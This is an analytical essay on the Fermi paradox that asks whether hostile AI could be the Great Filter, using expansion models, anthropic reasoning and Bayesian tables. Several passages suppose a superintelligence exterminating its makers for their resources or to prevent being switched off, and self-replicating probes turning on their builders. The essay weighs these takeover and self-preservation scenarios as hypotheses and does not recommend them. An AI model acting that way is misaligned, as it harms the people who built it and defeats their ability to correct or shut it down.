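| Destruction by AI | One or two | Up to 100 million machine successors | The machines also die out, stay home or escape our notice |
| Quiet stagnation for a billion years | About ten million | Their AI advisers | Their planets give off little that we could have detected |

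War is the simplest explanation of the silence because it can destroy both a civilization and its AI. But AI is then only one of several contributing causes. A civilization could fight a nuclear war without AI, and better control of nuclear weapons might save it even if its AI remained hard to control.

An AI that kills off its makers has to survive at least until they are gone. Garrett's conclusion mentions the end of both biological and machine civilizations, but his account of a superintelligence killing its makers doesn't explain why the machines would die too. The forum post *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* points out that the rise of AI means we must also explain the absence of machines, which is harder because machines could colonize the Galaxy more easily than living things could.

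Quiet stagnation is the easiest of the three to test. If the ten million civilizations were scattered evenly among 100 billion stars, one star in 10,000 would have one. At the density of stars near the Sun, the nearest civilization would probably be less than 100 light-years away. Future telescopes might look for artificial gases or lights on planets at that distance. If a search of enough planets found nothing, Popov's explanation could hold only if there were far fewer civilizations, in which case the silence would be less puzzling to begin with.

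### The case for a general pattern

Competition is the best reason to generalize from humanity's AI race to other civilizations. If natural selection leaves most new technological species divided into rival groups, each group has a reason to build AI early, because AI is useful in trade and research as well as war.

Physics helps to explain why AI might come before space settlement. Copying a finished program takes almost no resources, and engineers can test a new version within hours. But every kilogram that leaves Earth's gravity needs at least 63 million joules of energy, however good the rocket. Leaving a planet with the gravity of Mars would take about 13 million joules per kilogram, but settlers would still have to produce food, air and spare parts wherever they went.

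If this is right, the human example may be a good guide to other civilizations, as Curie's speck of radium chloride was to other samples and a lump of wax would not be. The argument gives good support to the second premise, that technological species develop AI early, and some support to the third, that they do so before settling other planets. But a species with one dominant government might take centuries over a step that rival human companies take in a few years.

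We can't infer from competition whether other technological species exist, so the first premise remains an assumption. Competition doesn't establish the fourth premise either. In the arms race table, racing left both groups worse off but didn't kill them. A race gives developers less time to make AI safe, but whether the result is fatal depends on how hard AI is to control, how quickly an error spreads and whether anyone can correct it. Some of these facts may be the same on every planet, but humanity's race isn't over, so we can't yet learn them from our own example.

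Garrett's advice to humanity also suggests that the fourth premise has exceptions. He calls for strict international regulation of AI, though he admits that it will be "very difficult, if not impossible" to achieve. If regulation could save us, it could presumably have saved some of the 100 million civilizations that his numbers imply, and AI alone would then be too weak a filter to explain the silence.

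## Whether machine successors would be visible

Garrett's explanation has another problem, even if no civilization ever manages to regulate AI. A superintelligence that killed its makers would probably outlive them. If it then spread from star to star, one expanding civilization would have replaced another, and the Great Silence would be as puzzling as before.

*Beware future filters* (Hanson 2010) describes the Great Filter as whatever prevents a dead star from giving rise to visible colonization. On that definition, an engineered plague could be part of the filter because it would leave nobody to travel, but an AI that visibly colonized the Galaxy could not, however many people it had killed. A post on the EA Forum credits Katja Grace with first making this point about AI, in a November 2010 article called *Light cone eating AI explosions are not filters*. (A light cone here is everything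 an expansion could reach without exceeding the speed of light.) The post adds that people often overlook the point, and that even Bostrom lists AI among the candidates for the filter. It also refers readers to Gregory Lewis and Robin Hanson.

The objection doesn't make AI any safer for its makers. Miller's *When two existential risks are better than one* treats the Great Filter and a hostile AI as separate, anti-correlated dangers, of which we face at most one.

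### How few launches would be enough

The force of the objection depends on how much difference a rare exception would make. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler argued that a machine able to copy itself from local materials could fill the Galaxy after a single launch. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, extends the argument to the whole universe with a deliberately simple model. It has three parameters:

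- the spawn rate λ, which is the chance per billion years that a given galaxy launches an expansion of its own;
- the speed u at which the expansion travels;
- the start time, before which nobody launches anything.

After a launch, the galaxy changes permanently from an untouched state to what Kipping calls an infected one. This means only that it no longer produces observers like us. A sphere then grows outward from it at speed u and converts every galaxy it reaches. The infected fraction of the universe is

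f = 1 − e⁻ˣ

where X is the expected number of launches that happened early enough and close enough to have reached a given galaxy by now. In a universe that did not expand, this number would be

X = λT + (π/3) n λ u³ T⁴

where n is the number of galaxies per unit of volume and T is the time since the start. The first term covers launches from the galaxy itself and the second covers launches from all the others. The second grows as the fourth power of time because the volume of each sphere grows as the cube of its age while new launches keep adding more spheres. Kipping's full calculation also includes the expansion of the universe, which slows the spread by carrying galaxies away from the advancing fronts.

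Kipping tries two start times. The cautious one, 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang, is based on Kepler-444, a star about 11 billion years old with five known small planets. Rocky planets therefore existed when the universe was about 2.8 billion years old, and Kipping adds the 4.5 billion years that Earth took to produce us. The other, 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, assumes that the first planets formed earlier or that evolution sometimes works faster.

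| Speed | Start time after the Big Bang | Half the universe infected if one launch per | 99.9% infected if one launch per |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of light speed | 7.3 billion years | 240,000 galaxies | 24,000 galaxies |
| A tenth of light speed | 4.5 billion years | 1 million galaxies | 100,000 galaxies |
| Near light speed | 4.5 billion years | 1 billion galaxies | 100 million galaxies |

The last column follows from the formula for f, since X is proportional to the spawn rate and must be ten times as large for 99.9 percent as for half. A sphere that expands ten times as fast reaches a thousand times the volume, so near the speed of light one launch per billion galaxies is enough. At about 100 billion stars per galaxy, that is one launch per 10²⁰ stars.

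These numbers are strong evidence against the AI-as-filter hypothesis. Garrett's numbers imply about 100 million civilizations over our Galaxy's history. If other galaxies are similar and AI replaces nearly every civilization, a million galaxies have produced about 100 trillion machine successors. Just one of them, expanding at a tenth of light speed, would be enough to fill half the universe.

The model puts a limit on our estimate of how often anyone launches, but it can't explain why launches are rare. AI might nearly always fail to spread. It is just as possible that hardly any planet produces a species capable of building AI, as Hanson suspects.

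Kipping also describes the filling of the universe as a rapid phase transition, and Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) compares it to water turning into steam. The transition is abrupt as a function of the spawn rate, but gradual in time. In the non-expanding version, X has to grow about 22-fold for the infected fraction to rise from 10 to 90 percent, which is a narrow range of spawn rates given that nobody knows the rate to within many powers of ten. But X grows as the fourth power of time, so reaching 90 percent takes a little more than twice as long as reaching 10 percent. The filling would still take billions of years, so living in a partly filled universe would not require a remarkable coincidence of timing.

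### What we would see coming

Kipping doesn't assume that infected galaxies look any different. The only evidence the model uses is that we exist in a galaxy nobody has converted, which is subject to an observation selection effect. As long as some untouched galaxies remain, every observer like us will live in one. Kipping accepts that, under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), we can therefore infer little from our existence about how many galaxies are infected.

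The self-indication assumption (SIA) gives a different answer. If observers arise more often where launches are more frequent, the number of observers in untouched galaxies is proportional to λ × e^(−kλ), where λ is the launch rate and the constant k depends on the speed and the start time.

A higher spawn rate produces more observers but leaves fewer untouched galaxies for them to live in. The product of these two effects is largest when about 63 percent of the universe is infected. Kipping describes this weighting as heuristic, and it depends on a disputed rule of reasoning.

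To learn more, we have to look at other galaxies, and what we could see there depends on how fast an expansion spreads. Suppose one that visibly alters galaxies begins 100 million light-years away. Ignoring the growth of the universe, its first light takes 100 million years to reach us. At a tenth of light speed, the expansion takes a billion years to arrive, so people here would have 900 million years to notice it. At half the speed of light they would have 100 million years, and at 99 percent only about one million. Slow expansions should therefore be easy to see, while the fastest would give almost no warning.

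The best-known model to use this fact is the "grabby aliens" model, which Robin Hanson, Daniel Martin, Calvin McCarter and Jonathan Paulson published in 2021. Moore (2022), in a review that shares their paper's title, *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, considers it a significant advance. Hanson and colleagues note that many stars will shine for trillions of years. If intelligent life requires several very hard evolutionary steps, most of it should appear much later than now, on planets where life has had longer to complete them. They explain our early arrival by proposing that loud civilizations expand, change the appearance of the space they occupy and prevent anyone else from arising there, so a species like ours has to appear before they fill the universe.

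"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" takes the number of hard steps from the history of life on Earth, and infers that loud civilizations expand quickly because we see no regions they have altered. To estimate how often such civilizations begin, it treats humanity's date as a random draw from the dates at which they arise. It concludes that loud civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe and that we might meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. The estimate of how often they begin is another case of reasoning from mediocrity, and is as uncertain as any estimate from a single draw.

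In 2025, Daniel Mills and colleagues challenged the assumption about hard steps in the published version of the reassessment discussed earlier. An evolutionary step may look unique because the first lineage to take it crowded out later ones, or because others took it and died out without leaving a trace. Humans may have appeared when they did because Earth's atmosphere had only recently become suitable for animals like us. If so, the timing of our appearance is not evidence of several improbable steps, and there is less reason to think we are early.

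Kipping cites this criticism as a reason for leaving hard steps out. But a constant spawn rate is also an assumption, and it makes the universe easier to fill. If the chance of having completed the steps grows as the sixth power of time, most launches are recent and the machines have not spread far. Filling half of a non-expanding universe then takes about 21 times as many launches as it would at a constant rate. That correction is large, but far too small to make a hypothesis that allows one exception in 100 trillion plausible.

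### Machines that die or stay at home

One reply is that the machines would not last either. An AI that helps fight a war may not be able to run a mine or make computer chips, and it will soon stop working if the people who maintain its power supply are dead.

Ivliev identifies what a machine successor would need to survive and spread: AI that can plan over long periods, robots that can build and repair, a way to make critical parts from local materials, computers that run for centuries, and a way to launch probes to other stars. Humans have early versions of some of these, but no industry beyond Earth that could keep running without supplies from home. If a civilization develops dangerous AI well before it has such an industry, AI could destroy everyone in the interval and leave no successor. This gives the reply a cause that might operate on many planets.

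This explanation works best for wars and accidents. A superintelligence that killed its makers deliberately, as Garrett imagines, would have good reason to wait until it could manage without them. Even in a war, some people might survive and rebuild. A commenter on the LessWrong post *We take it for granted that evolution supports expansion* points out that alien AIs explain the silence poorly unless they destroy themselves or choose not to expand "every single time".

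Perhaps the machines survive but have no reason to leave their planet. One reader of Centauri Dreams asks what return anyone could expect from investing in a one-way probe. An AI whose goal is to run one power grid might have no use for another star. However, an AI that kills its makers for their space and energy, as in Garrett's account, also has a reason to leave its planet. An AI that killed its makers and stayed at home would need a more limited reason to kill, such as preventing people from switching it off.

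Even if that is the usual case, assuming that it holds for every AI is the monocultural fallacy, applied to machines instead of aliens. An AI's goals depend on how its makers built it, and the makers would be different species. If only one in a million of Garrett's 100 million machine successors left home, that would still be 100 in our Galaxy alone.

Some researchers accept that a few machines would set out but doubt that they would get everywhere. Geoffrey Landis proposed in 1998 that if probes have a limited range and some colonies never send out more, expansion leaves large empty regions, and we could live in one. Kipping answers that later versions of this idea rely partly on some planets being more pleasant to settle than others, which should affect machines less. In 1983 Carl Sagan and William Newman suggested that civilizations might build probes to hunt down self-copying ones. Duncan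 Forgan tested this in 2019 and found that the hunters generally would not reduce the number of self-copying probes by much.

A physical obstacle would be a better reply because it would apply to every civilization. Another Centauri Dreams reader points out that nobody knows whether a probe can survive the trip and then copy itself for many generations without degrading. Error-correcting codes can keep a program almost perfectly intact, so the harder problem is building a complete factory from the materials on an asteroid. Alex Ellery argued in 2022 that self-replicating probes are imminent because engineers can already 3D-print electric motors and have identified a way to print neural network circuits. But no machine has yet copied itself from raw materials.

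### Quiet expansion

Ivliev accepts that machines would spread but doubts that we would notice them. In his scenario, a civilization sends one small probe a year for 10,000 years, enough to reach every star within 100 light-years. Each successful probe builds two or three more. After a few million years there are between a million and a billion outposts, which are dormant most of the time, communicate rarely and stay away from planets with life.

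Such a network would be almost impossible to see from a distance. Even if a billion outposts each used a gigawatt, as much as a large power station, together they would use about one part in 10¹⁹ of the light the Galaxy emits. Quiet expansion also avoids Kipping's limit, because machines that leave living planets alone don't prevent observers from evolving. The network could therefore reach every star in the Galaxy and still be consistent with our existence and our failure to detect anyone else.

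This reply allows machines to leave home, but it requires every machine near enough for us to see to remain inconspicuous for as long as it exists. Ivliev expects planners to limit replication because uncontrolled copying is dangerous. Centauri Dreams describes how copying errors could undermine such limits over millions of years, until some probes began producing destructive offspring. Restraint also seems less likely from an AI that has just exterminated its makers to get their resources. Quiet expansion is therefore more plausible for a careful civilization and its AI than for the machine successor in Garrett's account.

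Ivliev doesn't think quiet machines surround us, because if they did, we should find at least a few probes in the Solar System. That conclusion is premature, since he also considers the search for artifacts underdeveloped and grants that a small, inactive one would be very hard to detect.

### Technology that levels off

*A Less Terrifying Universe?* (Corbet, 2025) proposes that the Galaxy contains a modest number of technological civilizations, perhaps 100,000, whose technology has stopped improving at a level somewhat above ours. Corbet chose that number as roughly the midpoint, in powers of ten, between one civilization and ten billion. In this scenario, the civilizations either cannot enclose a star to collect its light or do not want to. If machine intelligence ever grows out of control, Corbet expects that growth to change the virtual world much more than the physical one.

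Corbet cites as evidence of a plateau the slowing of Moore's law, the decline in energy use per person in the United States since 1979, and a study that found scientific papers and patents becoming less disruptive. These are recent trends in one civilization, and the energy trend comes from one country. The stronger part of the argument is that any limits the laws of physics place on technology apply to every species.

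But the plateau would have to be low enough to rule out probes, and Corbet accepts that it probably isn't, since even technology close to ours might reach the nearest stars. Corbet suggests that boredom and fear would stop the explorers instead. After meeting about 100 civilizations much like itself, a species would expect to learn little from the next one, and would worry that its self-copying probes might turn on it. If its probes advanced at a thousandth of the speed of light, the species would reach this point after about 1.9 million years and 1,800 light-years, having explored roughly a thousandth of the Galaxy.

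The assumption that civilizations would give up exploring is the weakest link in the argument, as Corbet acknowledges it may be. Even if 99.99 percent of the 100,000 civilizations gave up, ten would continue, and any one of them could cross the Galaxy in about 100 million years at the slow pace Corbet assumes.

The plateau also does little to support the AI-as-filter hypothesis. In Corbet's Galaxy, civilizations typically live much longer than humanity has so far, and AI doesn't kill them. If technology stops improving before anyone can build a superintelligence, that would explain why we see no machine successors, but it would also mean that no superintelligence has destroyed a civilization.

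### What to look for

Corbet's proposal may be the easiest to test. The Square Kilometre Array, a radio telescope now under construction, might detect radio leakage like Earth's from about 650 light-years away. If 100,000 civilizations are spread evenly through the Galaxy's disc, about ten are within that distance. Finding one would support the proposal and count against any filter that destroys nearly all civilizations within 200 years. A thorough search that found none would mean that such civilizations are rarer than Corbet supposes or no longer leak radio waves. Corbet's paper acknowledges that finding a powerful beacon, a structure built around a star or an alien artifact in the Solar System would refute the proposal.

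An artifact would be the best evidence for quiet expansion. Ivliev recommends searching the Moon, asteroids and stable orbits, where a small object could last for a very long time, and Paul Davies and Robert Wagner have proposed searching existing photographs of the lunar surface. Each thorough search that finds nothing makes an old network of probes less likely, though a network that left a single dead machine per star system would be hard to rule out.

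Astronomers search for loud expansion by looking for waste heat. In 2015 Roger Griffith and colleagues reported on about 100,000 galaxies observed by the WISE infrared satellite and found none that was obviously turning most of its starlight into heat. This is good evidence against loud machines nearby, but weaker evidence about the universe as a whole, because an expansion converts neighboring galaxies together, so the galaxies are not independent tests. If no expansion has reached us, it probably hasn't reached most of our neighbors either. Surveys of more distant galaxies would be more informative. A slow expansion would appear as a huge, roughly spherical region of altered galaxies surrounded by normal ones.

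Finding such a region would end the Great Silence, so we would no longer need AI to explain it. We might still not know whether the machines had killed their makers, outlived them or been sent out by them. Dead planets with the remains of an industrial civilization and no working machines would better support the AI-as-filter hypothesis, but we would still need some way to tell whether a war had been fought with AI.

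## What the silence says about our own prospects

Astronomers have found no signals, probes or ruined planets that could show us how technological species end. Some authors think this absence is a warning about our future. Others think it is mostly evidence that life or intelligence is rare, and that we can learn hardly anything about our future from it.

### The case for alarm

Hanson warned in 1998 that the easier the steps behind us were, the harder the ones ahead must be. Bostrom (2008) argued in *Where Are They?* that if almost all intelligent species go extinct before they can colonize space, we should expect the same, because we have no reason to think we will be luckier than other species at our stage.

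Bostrom argues that a catastrophe could explain the silence only if it destroyed nearly every advanced civilization. Asteroids and supervolcanoes are too unreliable, since some civilizations would be lucky enough to escape them. A collapse like Rome's only causes a delay, and a species that collapsed a thousand times before succeeding could still have reached us hundreds of millions of years ago. Bostrom thinks the most plausible candidate is some technology that virtually every advanced civilization discovers and almost none survives.

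Ćirković points out in *Fermi's Paradox* that the same inference works for other causes. If natural disasters explain the silence, they must be more frequent than Earth's history suggests, and we are here by luck. If global dictatorships permanently stop progress everywhere, we have little chance of avoiding one.

But Ćirković doesn't think the silence has to make us pessimistic, because whatever caused it may be over. For example, gamma-ray bursts, enormous explosions in space, might have repeatedly destroyed complex life across much of the Galaxy. *Fermi and Lotka* cites a study by Tsvi Piran and Raul Jimenez that found it nearly certain that such bursts prevented life from evolving in the early universe. If the bursts have since become rarer, many species may only now be reaching our stage, and whatever held them back need not threaten us.

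### How far the silence should move us

An example shows what the pessimistic inference depends on. Suppose we consider it equally probable that no other technological species ever arose in the region we can check and that 1,000 did. Suppose also that we give a 10 percent probability to a deadly hypothesis, on which only one in 1,000 species at our stage survives to become visible across space, and 90 percent to a mild hypothesis, on which half do.

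If no other species arose, silence is certain. If 1,000 species arose and the deadly hypothesis is true, the chance that none became visible is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If the mild hypothesis is true instead, that chance is 0.5¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹.

| Other species that arose | Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of silence | Prior × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Deadly | 0.05 | 1 | 0.050 |
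| None | Mild | 0.45 | 1 | 0.450 |
| 1,000 | Deadly | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.018 |
| 1,000 | Mild | 0.45 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

The last column adds up to 0.518, and the deadly rows contribute 0.068 of that. After hearing nothing, we should give the deadly hypothesis a probability of 0.068/0.518, or about 13 percent. Our own chance of surviving to become visible falls only from 45 to 43 percent.

The silence has a much larger effect on the probability that 1,000 species arose. That probability drops from 50 percent to 3.5 percent, because an empty region would be silent even without a late filter.

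The pessimistic inference is valid, but its strength depends on how confident we are that other species arose. If we were certain that 1,000 had arisen, the first two rows would disappear, and the probability of the deadly hypothesis would rise to nearly 100 percent. Someone who began 90 percent sure that they had arisen would end up giving the deadly hypothesis a probability of 32 percent, and someone who began 99 percent sure would give it 81 percent.

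A deadlier late filter would change the result only a little. If only one species in a billion survived under the deadly hypothesis, the 13 percent figure would rise to 18 percent. In general, if we start with a probability *a* that nobody else arose, and our beliefs about early and late filters are independent, the silence can multiply the odds of a late filter by at most 1/*a*. In the example, *a* is one half, so the odds can at most double.

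### Dissolving the paradox

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that most writers have greatly underestimated the probability that no other technological civilization arose. The usual practice is to multiply single best guesses for each factor in the Drake equation, which treats every guess as if it were certain.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses an imaginary example to show how multiplying best guesses can mislead. In it, the chance of a civilization arising around a given star is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so their product is one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars we would then expect 100 civilizations, and the chance of finding none would be about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if we draw the factors at random from their ranges, the galaxy is empty 21 percent of the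 time, because several factors sometimes turn out low together and make the product tiny.

Sandberg and colleagues first apply this to the Drake equation by drawing values for each factor at random from the published estimates. The average result is 53 million detectable civilizations in the Galaxy, but 30 percent of the results are below 1. People who trust these estimates should therefore think there is roughly a one in three chance that we are alone in the Galaxy.

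Their second method uses their own judgment of how uncertain each factor is. The origin of life is by far the most uncertain, since nobody knows how quickly chemistry can produce life or how much suitable material a young planet contains. They center the rate on one origin per habitable planet but give it a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten. The mean number of civilizations is then 27 million, and the median is 0.32. They find a 52 percent probability that we are alone in the Galaxy and a 38 percent probability that we are alone in the observable universe. Even with the most optimistic published values for every other factor, the probabilities are 41 and 32 percent.

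These figures don't yet account for the silence, and its effect depends on what we think we would have noticed. The failure to find signals from 1,000 nearby stars raises the first probability only from 52 to 53 percent. If we assume that civilizations would have settled the Galaxy by now, the absence of any settlement raises it to 99.6 percent. For the observable universe, the corresponding figures are 39 and 85 percent.

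Sandberg and colleagues find that the silence should most lower our estimates of the factors we knew least about. Their median for the fraction of habitable planets on which life arises falls by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, depending on the evidence, while their median for L, the lifetime of civilizations, falls by a factor of about 2 at most. They conclude that the silence is "only very weak evidence about whether we will soon go extinct", and call pessimism based on it unfounded.

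Their choice of ranges partly explains this result. They assume that at least one intelligent species in 100 becomes detectable, which excludes an extreme filter at that step. Their calculation for settlement depends on how many civilizations have ever arisen, so L cancels out. As a result, the strongest evidence they consider cannot lower their estimate of L. They acknowledge that their conclusion would change if the fraction of species that become detectable were radically uncertain, or if we knew the factors behind us to within seven powers of ten.

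But wider ranges for the late steps would not justify the original alarm. With a 38 percent probability that nobody else arose, the silence can multiply the odds of a late filter by at most 2.6, which would raise our 10 percent probability of one to 23 percent. A pessimist would need a reason to be nearly certain that others arose to justify a much higher figure.

### The self-indication assumption

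The self-indication assumption (SIA) provides such a reason, because it favors hypotheses with more observers in our situation. If we count species, the first two rows of the table contain one species like us and the last two contain 1,001, so we multiply the 0.018 in the third row by 1,001, which gives about 18.4. The four rows now add up to about 18.9, and the probability of the deadly hypothesis is about 98 percent. Our chance of surviving to become visible falls to about 1 percent.

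Grace (2010), in *SIA doomsday*, argued that the Great Filter is probably ahead of us. A strong early filter would leave few species at our stage, so SIA counts heavily against it, but the silence still requires a strong filter somewhere. SIA therefore gives us reason for alarm here, even though it cancels the universal doomsday argument.

Hanson was convinced, and reported in *Very Bad News* that he had drastically raised his estimate of the risk to humanity's survival and was far more eager to improve refuges. The forum post *[Resolved] Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* begins with an objection that its writer later withdrew. Grace later wrote a thesis comparing three rules for this kind of reasoning. According to its abstract, which *Katja Grace waxes Meteuphoric* (2015) reproduces, two of them reliably imply that people have underestimated extinction risk, while the result under the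 self-sampling assumption (SSA) depends on the numbers.

Anyone who uses SIA in this way has to accept that our existence alone, before we look at the sky, raises the probability from 50 percent to 99.9 percent that 1,000 other species arose. We then interpret the silence as anyone would who was already convinced that the region was full of life. A reader who finds that surprising first step unreasonable has no reason to accept the 98 percent.

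*SIA won't doom you* objects that arguments about the filter depend on time, and that we know roughly how old the Galaxy is. This matters because many species might be reaching our stage at about the same time, before any could spread. SIA also favors that possibility, which requires no late filter.

Another objection is that SIA may prove too much. Surviving civilizations might be able to run detailed simulations of species like ours, including a silent sky. If each survivor simulated a million of them, nearly all the species that seem to be in our situation would be simulations, and most would exist where the mild hypothesis was true and 500 civilizations had survived. The probability of the deadly hypothesis in the example would then drop to about 0.02 percent. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* defends a reply of this kind. Many people will find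 its conclusion that we are probably simulated no easier to accept than the conclusion that we are doomed.

The 98 percent is the probability of the deadly hypothesis, under which almost no species becomes visible. That could be because they die out or because they live quietly on their own planets for a billion years, so the figure is not a probability of extinction. If we began by dividing the 10 percent equally between extinction and permanent obscurity, SIA would leave each at about 49 percent.

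### A killer that can be seen

Suppose the killer is an AI that spreads visibly after destroying its makers, as an AI that could use the resources of other stars probably would. Under the deadly hypothesis, 999 of every 1,000 species then produce a visible AI and the remaining one becomes visible itself, so if 1,000 species had arisen, silence would be impossible.

The third row of the table therefore falls to zero, and the fourth was already almost zero. That leaves only the rows in which nobody else arose, with values of 0.05 and 0.45, so the probability of the deadly hypothesis stays at 10 percent. SIA makes no difference, because multiplying the last two rows by 1,001 still leaves them near zero.

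The AI need not always spread. If only one in 100 AIs that destroy their makers did so, SIA would still give a figure of about 10 percent, because we would expect ten visible AIs among 1,000 dead species. If only one in 1,000 did, the figure would be 94 percent. To treat SIA and the silence as a warning about AI, we would have to believe that almost every AI that destroys its makers then dies, stays at home or hides.

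### Two estimates from 2026

Rahvar and Rouhani's upper bound of 5,000 years on the average lifetime of civilizations is conditional in the same way. They assume that every habitable planet produces a technological species, which is like being certain in the example that 1,000 species arose. Under that assumption, a short lifetime is the only explanation left for the silence.

Even then, the silence doesn't strictly require a lifetime L below 5,000 years, because two or more civilizations could coexist without ever meeting, as Rahvar and Rouhani accept. At a tenth of the speed of light, neighbors in a galaxy with N civilizations would need about 300,000/√N years to reach each other. On their assumptions N is L/5,000, so civilizations would last long enough to make the trip only if L were above about 77,000 years. Rahvar and Rouhani treat lifetimes between 5,000 and 100,000 years as fully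 consistent with the absence of contact.

Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, estimate how likely we were to hear from anyone in the 65 years we have been listening. In their model, each habitable planet moves at random between four stages: no life, primitive life, intelligent life, and a "Space Age" in which a civilization can send and receive signals. We make contact if a signal from a planet within 500 light-years reaches us during those 65 years. They ran the model with 100,000 random combinations of values for how long the stages last and how often life or intelligence dies out.

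If 60 percent of stars have a habitable planet, the median probability of contact is below 0.42. Among cases in which a Space Age takes about 4.5 billion years to arrive, as it did on Earth, and lasts between 100 and 10,000 years, the median is below 0.06. With a contact probability of 0.06, we would hear nothing 94 percent of the time even though other civilizations arise, so our failure to hear a signal would be very weak evidence that they don't exist. But without the restriction to Earth-like histories, most of the probabilities are close to either 0 or 1, so in many of the imagined galaxies we should almost certainly have heard something.

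Spahn and Teufl cap the average Space Age at 10,000 years, so these results don't show that long-lived civilizations would go unnoticed. They defend short lifetimes partly by pointing out that human civilizations have rarely lasted more than a millennium, an argument with the same weaknesses as Shermer's list. The model also leaves out interstellar travel, so it concerns only the absence of signals.

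Slow evolution and short Space Ages are both unusually common among the cases with a contact probability of 5 percent or less, so in this model the silence does provide some evidence that civilizations are short-lived. Sandberg and colleagues' condition explains this result, because Spahn and Teufl let the origin of life take between a million and ten billion years on average. That range covers only four powers of ten, which is too narrow for the rarity of life to account for nearly all of the silence.

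### What a discovery would change

Bostrom hopes that space probes will find Mars sterile. Fossil bacteria would be bad news, a trilobite would be very bad, and a vertebrate-like skeleton would be "by far the worst news ever printed on a newspaper cover". A more complex fossil would show that more of the evolutionary steps behind us are easy.

The effect in the example depends on why nobody else might have arisen. Suppose we think that, if nobody did, there is a 50 percent chance that the obstacle was the origin of life, 40 percent that it was a step between microbes and simple animals, 9 percent that it was a step between simple animals and vertebrates, and 1 percent that it came later. Life that arose independently on Mars would rule out every obstacle it had passed.

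| Independent life found on Mars | Share of the "nobody else arose" possibility left | Probability of the deadly hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| None so far | 100% | 13% |
| Microbes | 50% | 16% |
| Simple animals | 10% | 34% |
| Vertebrates | 1% | 81% |

Finding microbes would therefore be only slightly bad news for anyone who thinks that later steps may also have been hard. For someone who accepts SIA, the figure is already 98 percent and can barely rise. If what destroys civilizations is an AI that always spreads visibly, the figure stays at 10 percent even if we find vertebrates.

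The life would also need to have arisen independently. Meteorites have carried rock from Mars to Earth, and Hanson notes that if they carried life from one planet to the other, we would learn little about how easily life starts from finding it on both. If life is older than the Solar System and arrived from elsewhere, that could even be encouraging, because evolution might have had ten billion years for its hard steps and more of the filter could be behind us.

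Verendel and Häggström (2016), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, examined whether Bayes' rule supports Hanson and Bostrom's view that finding extraterrestrial life would be bad news. They wrote the problem as a product, Npq, where N is the number of planets that could support life, p is the chance that one of them produces a civilization like ours, and q is the chance that such a civilization then becomes visible across the universe. The silence implies that Npq is not very large. Finding life would suggest that p is larger than we thought, so q would seem to be smaller. They found that this conclusion depends critically on the prior.

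Finding another species at our stage could be a good sign for us if the chance of reaching our stage and the chance of getting further have a common cause. Imagine a billion habitable planets on which life must survive five dangers to reach our stage and five more to become visible. We don't know whether the chance of surviving each danger is one in ten or one in 100. In the first case, about 10,000 species reach our stage, but each has only a one in 100,000 chance of becoming visible, so the sky is probably silent. In the second, we are probably alone, and our chance of becoming visible is one in ten billion. Finding another species at our stage would point to the first case, in which our chance, though still tiny, is 100,000 times higher.

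*Fermi and Lotka* reaches a similar conclusion. It treats the filter as the cumulative effect of ongoing dangers, so finding complex life elsewhere would be good news because it would show that life can survive many of them. This is plausible for asteroids and volcanoes, which threaten both trilobites and humans, but less so for engineered viruses or AI, because the survival of trilobites is not evidence that we can survive those.

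A technosignature, meaning any detectable sign of technology, would be more direct evidence, because it would show that another species had passed every step that we have. Hanson thinks a radio signal would be worse news the closer its source. A signal from 100 light-years away, rather than 1,000, would suggest that civilizations like the sender's are about 1,000 times as common, and so that many more of them have failed to spread.

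Our conclusion should also depend on how many species failed for each one that succeeded. Suppose we found exactly one other civilization that had become visible across space. If we knew that 1,000 species had arisen, the deadly hypothesis would be almost certain, because under the mild one we would expect about 500 successes. If we knew that only two had arisen, the probability of the deadly hypothesis would fall from 10 percent to about 0.04 percent.

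Crawford describes two searches that could help us count the failures. Telescopes may eventually show whether planets with rich biospheres are common. If they are, and none shows any sign of technology, the filter may lie between complex life and technology, a step we have already taken. Crawford notes that the inhabitants might instead be hiding.

The other search is for microscopic specks of manufactured material in lunar soil. Any species that mined asteroids would produce a lot of debris, and the pressure of starlight would push the smallest pieces into interstellar space. Such specks could reach us from civilizations that died billions of years ago or never meant anyone to find them. If the specks were plentiful, we would know that many species had reached space and none had visibly spread, which would supply the premise missing from the pessimists' argument.

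## What these arguments add to forecasts of AI risk

Nobody has found manufactured particles in lunar soil or any other trace of an alien civilization that failed, while people are learning more about AI every month. Forecasters therefore have to decide how much weight to give an argument about all civilizations relative to direct evidence about ours.

### Combining general and direct evidence

Suppose you start with a 10 percent probability that advanced AI will destroy us, and a general argument about civilizations doubles the odds. Doubling was the most the silence could do to the odds of a late filter in the earlier example, where we gave a 50 percent chance that other species had arisen. Direct evidence then multiplies the odds of AI destroying us by its own likelihood ratio.

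| Direct evidence | Probability without the general argument | Probability with it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 18% |
| 9 times as probable if AI will destroy us | 50% | 67% |
| 100 times as probable if AI will destroy us | 92% | 96% |
| 100 times as probable if it will not | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The general argument matters most when the direct evidence leaves us undecided. In the last row it still doubles the risk, but so would correcting a modest mistake about the direct evidence, such as using a ratio of 100 instead of 50.

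We can multiply the two ratios like this only if the general and direct evidence are independent once we know whether the hypothesis is true, and often they aren't. Suppose half the houses of a certain design burn down because of faulty wiring. If you live in one and an electrician replaces all the wiring, the record of fires should no longer worry you, because it was evidence only about the wiring. Statisticians say that the direct evidence screens off the general evidence.

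But suppose the houses burn down and nobody knows why. If an electrician inspects yours and finds nothing wrong, that is little comfort, because the burned houses may have passed inspection too.

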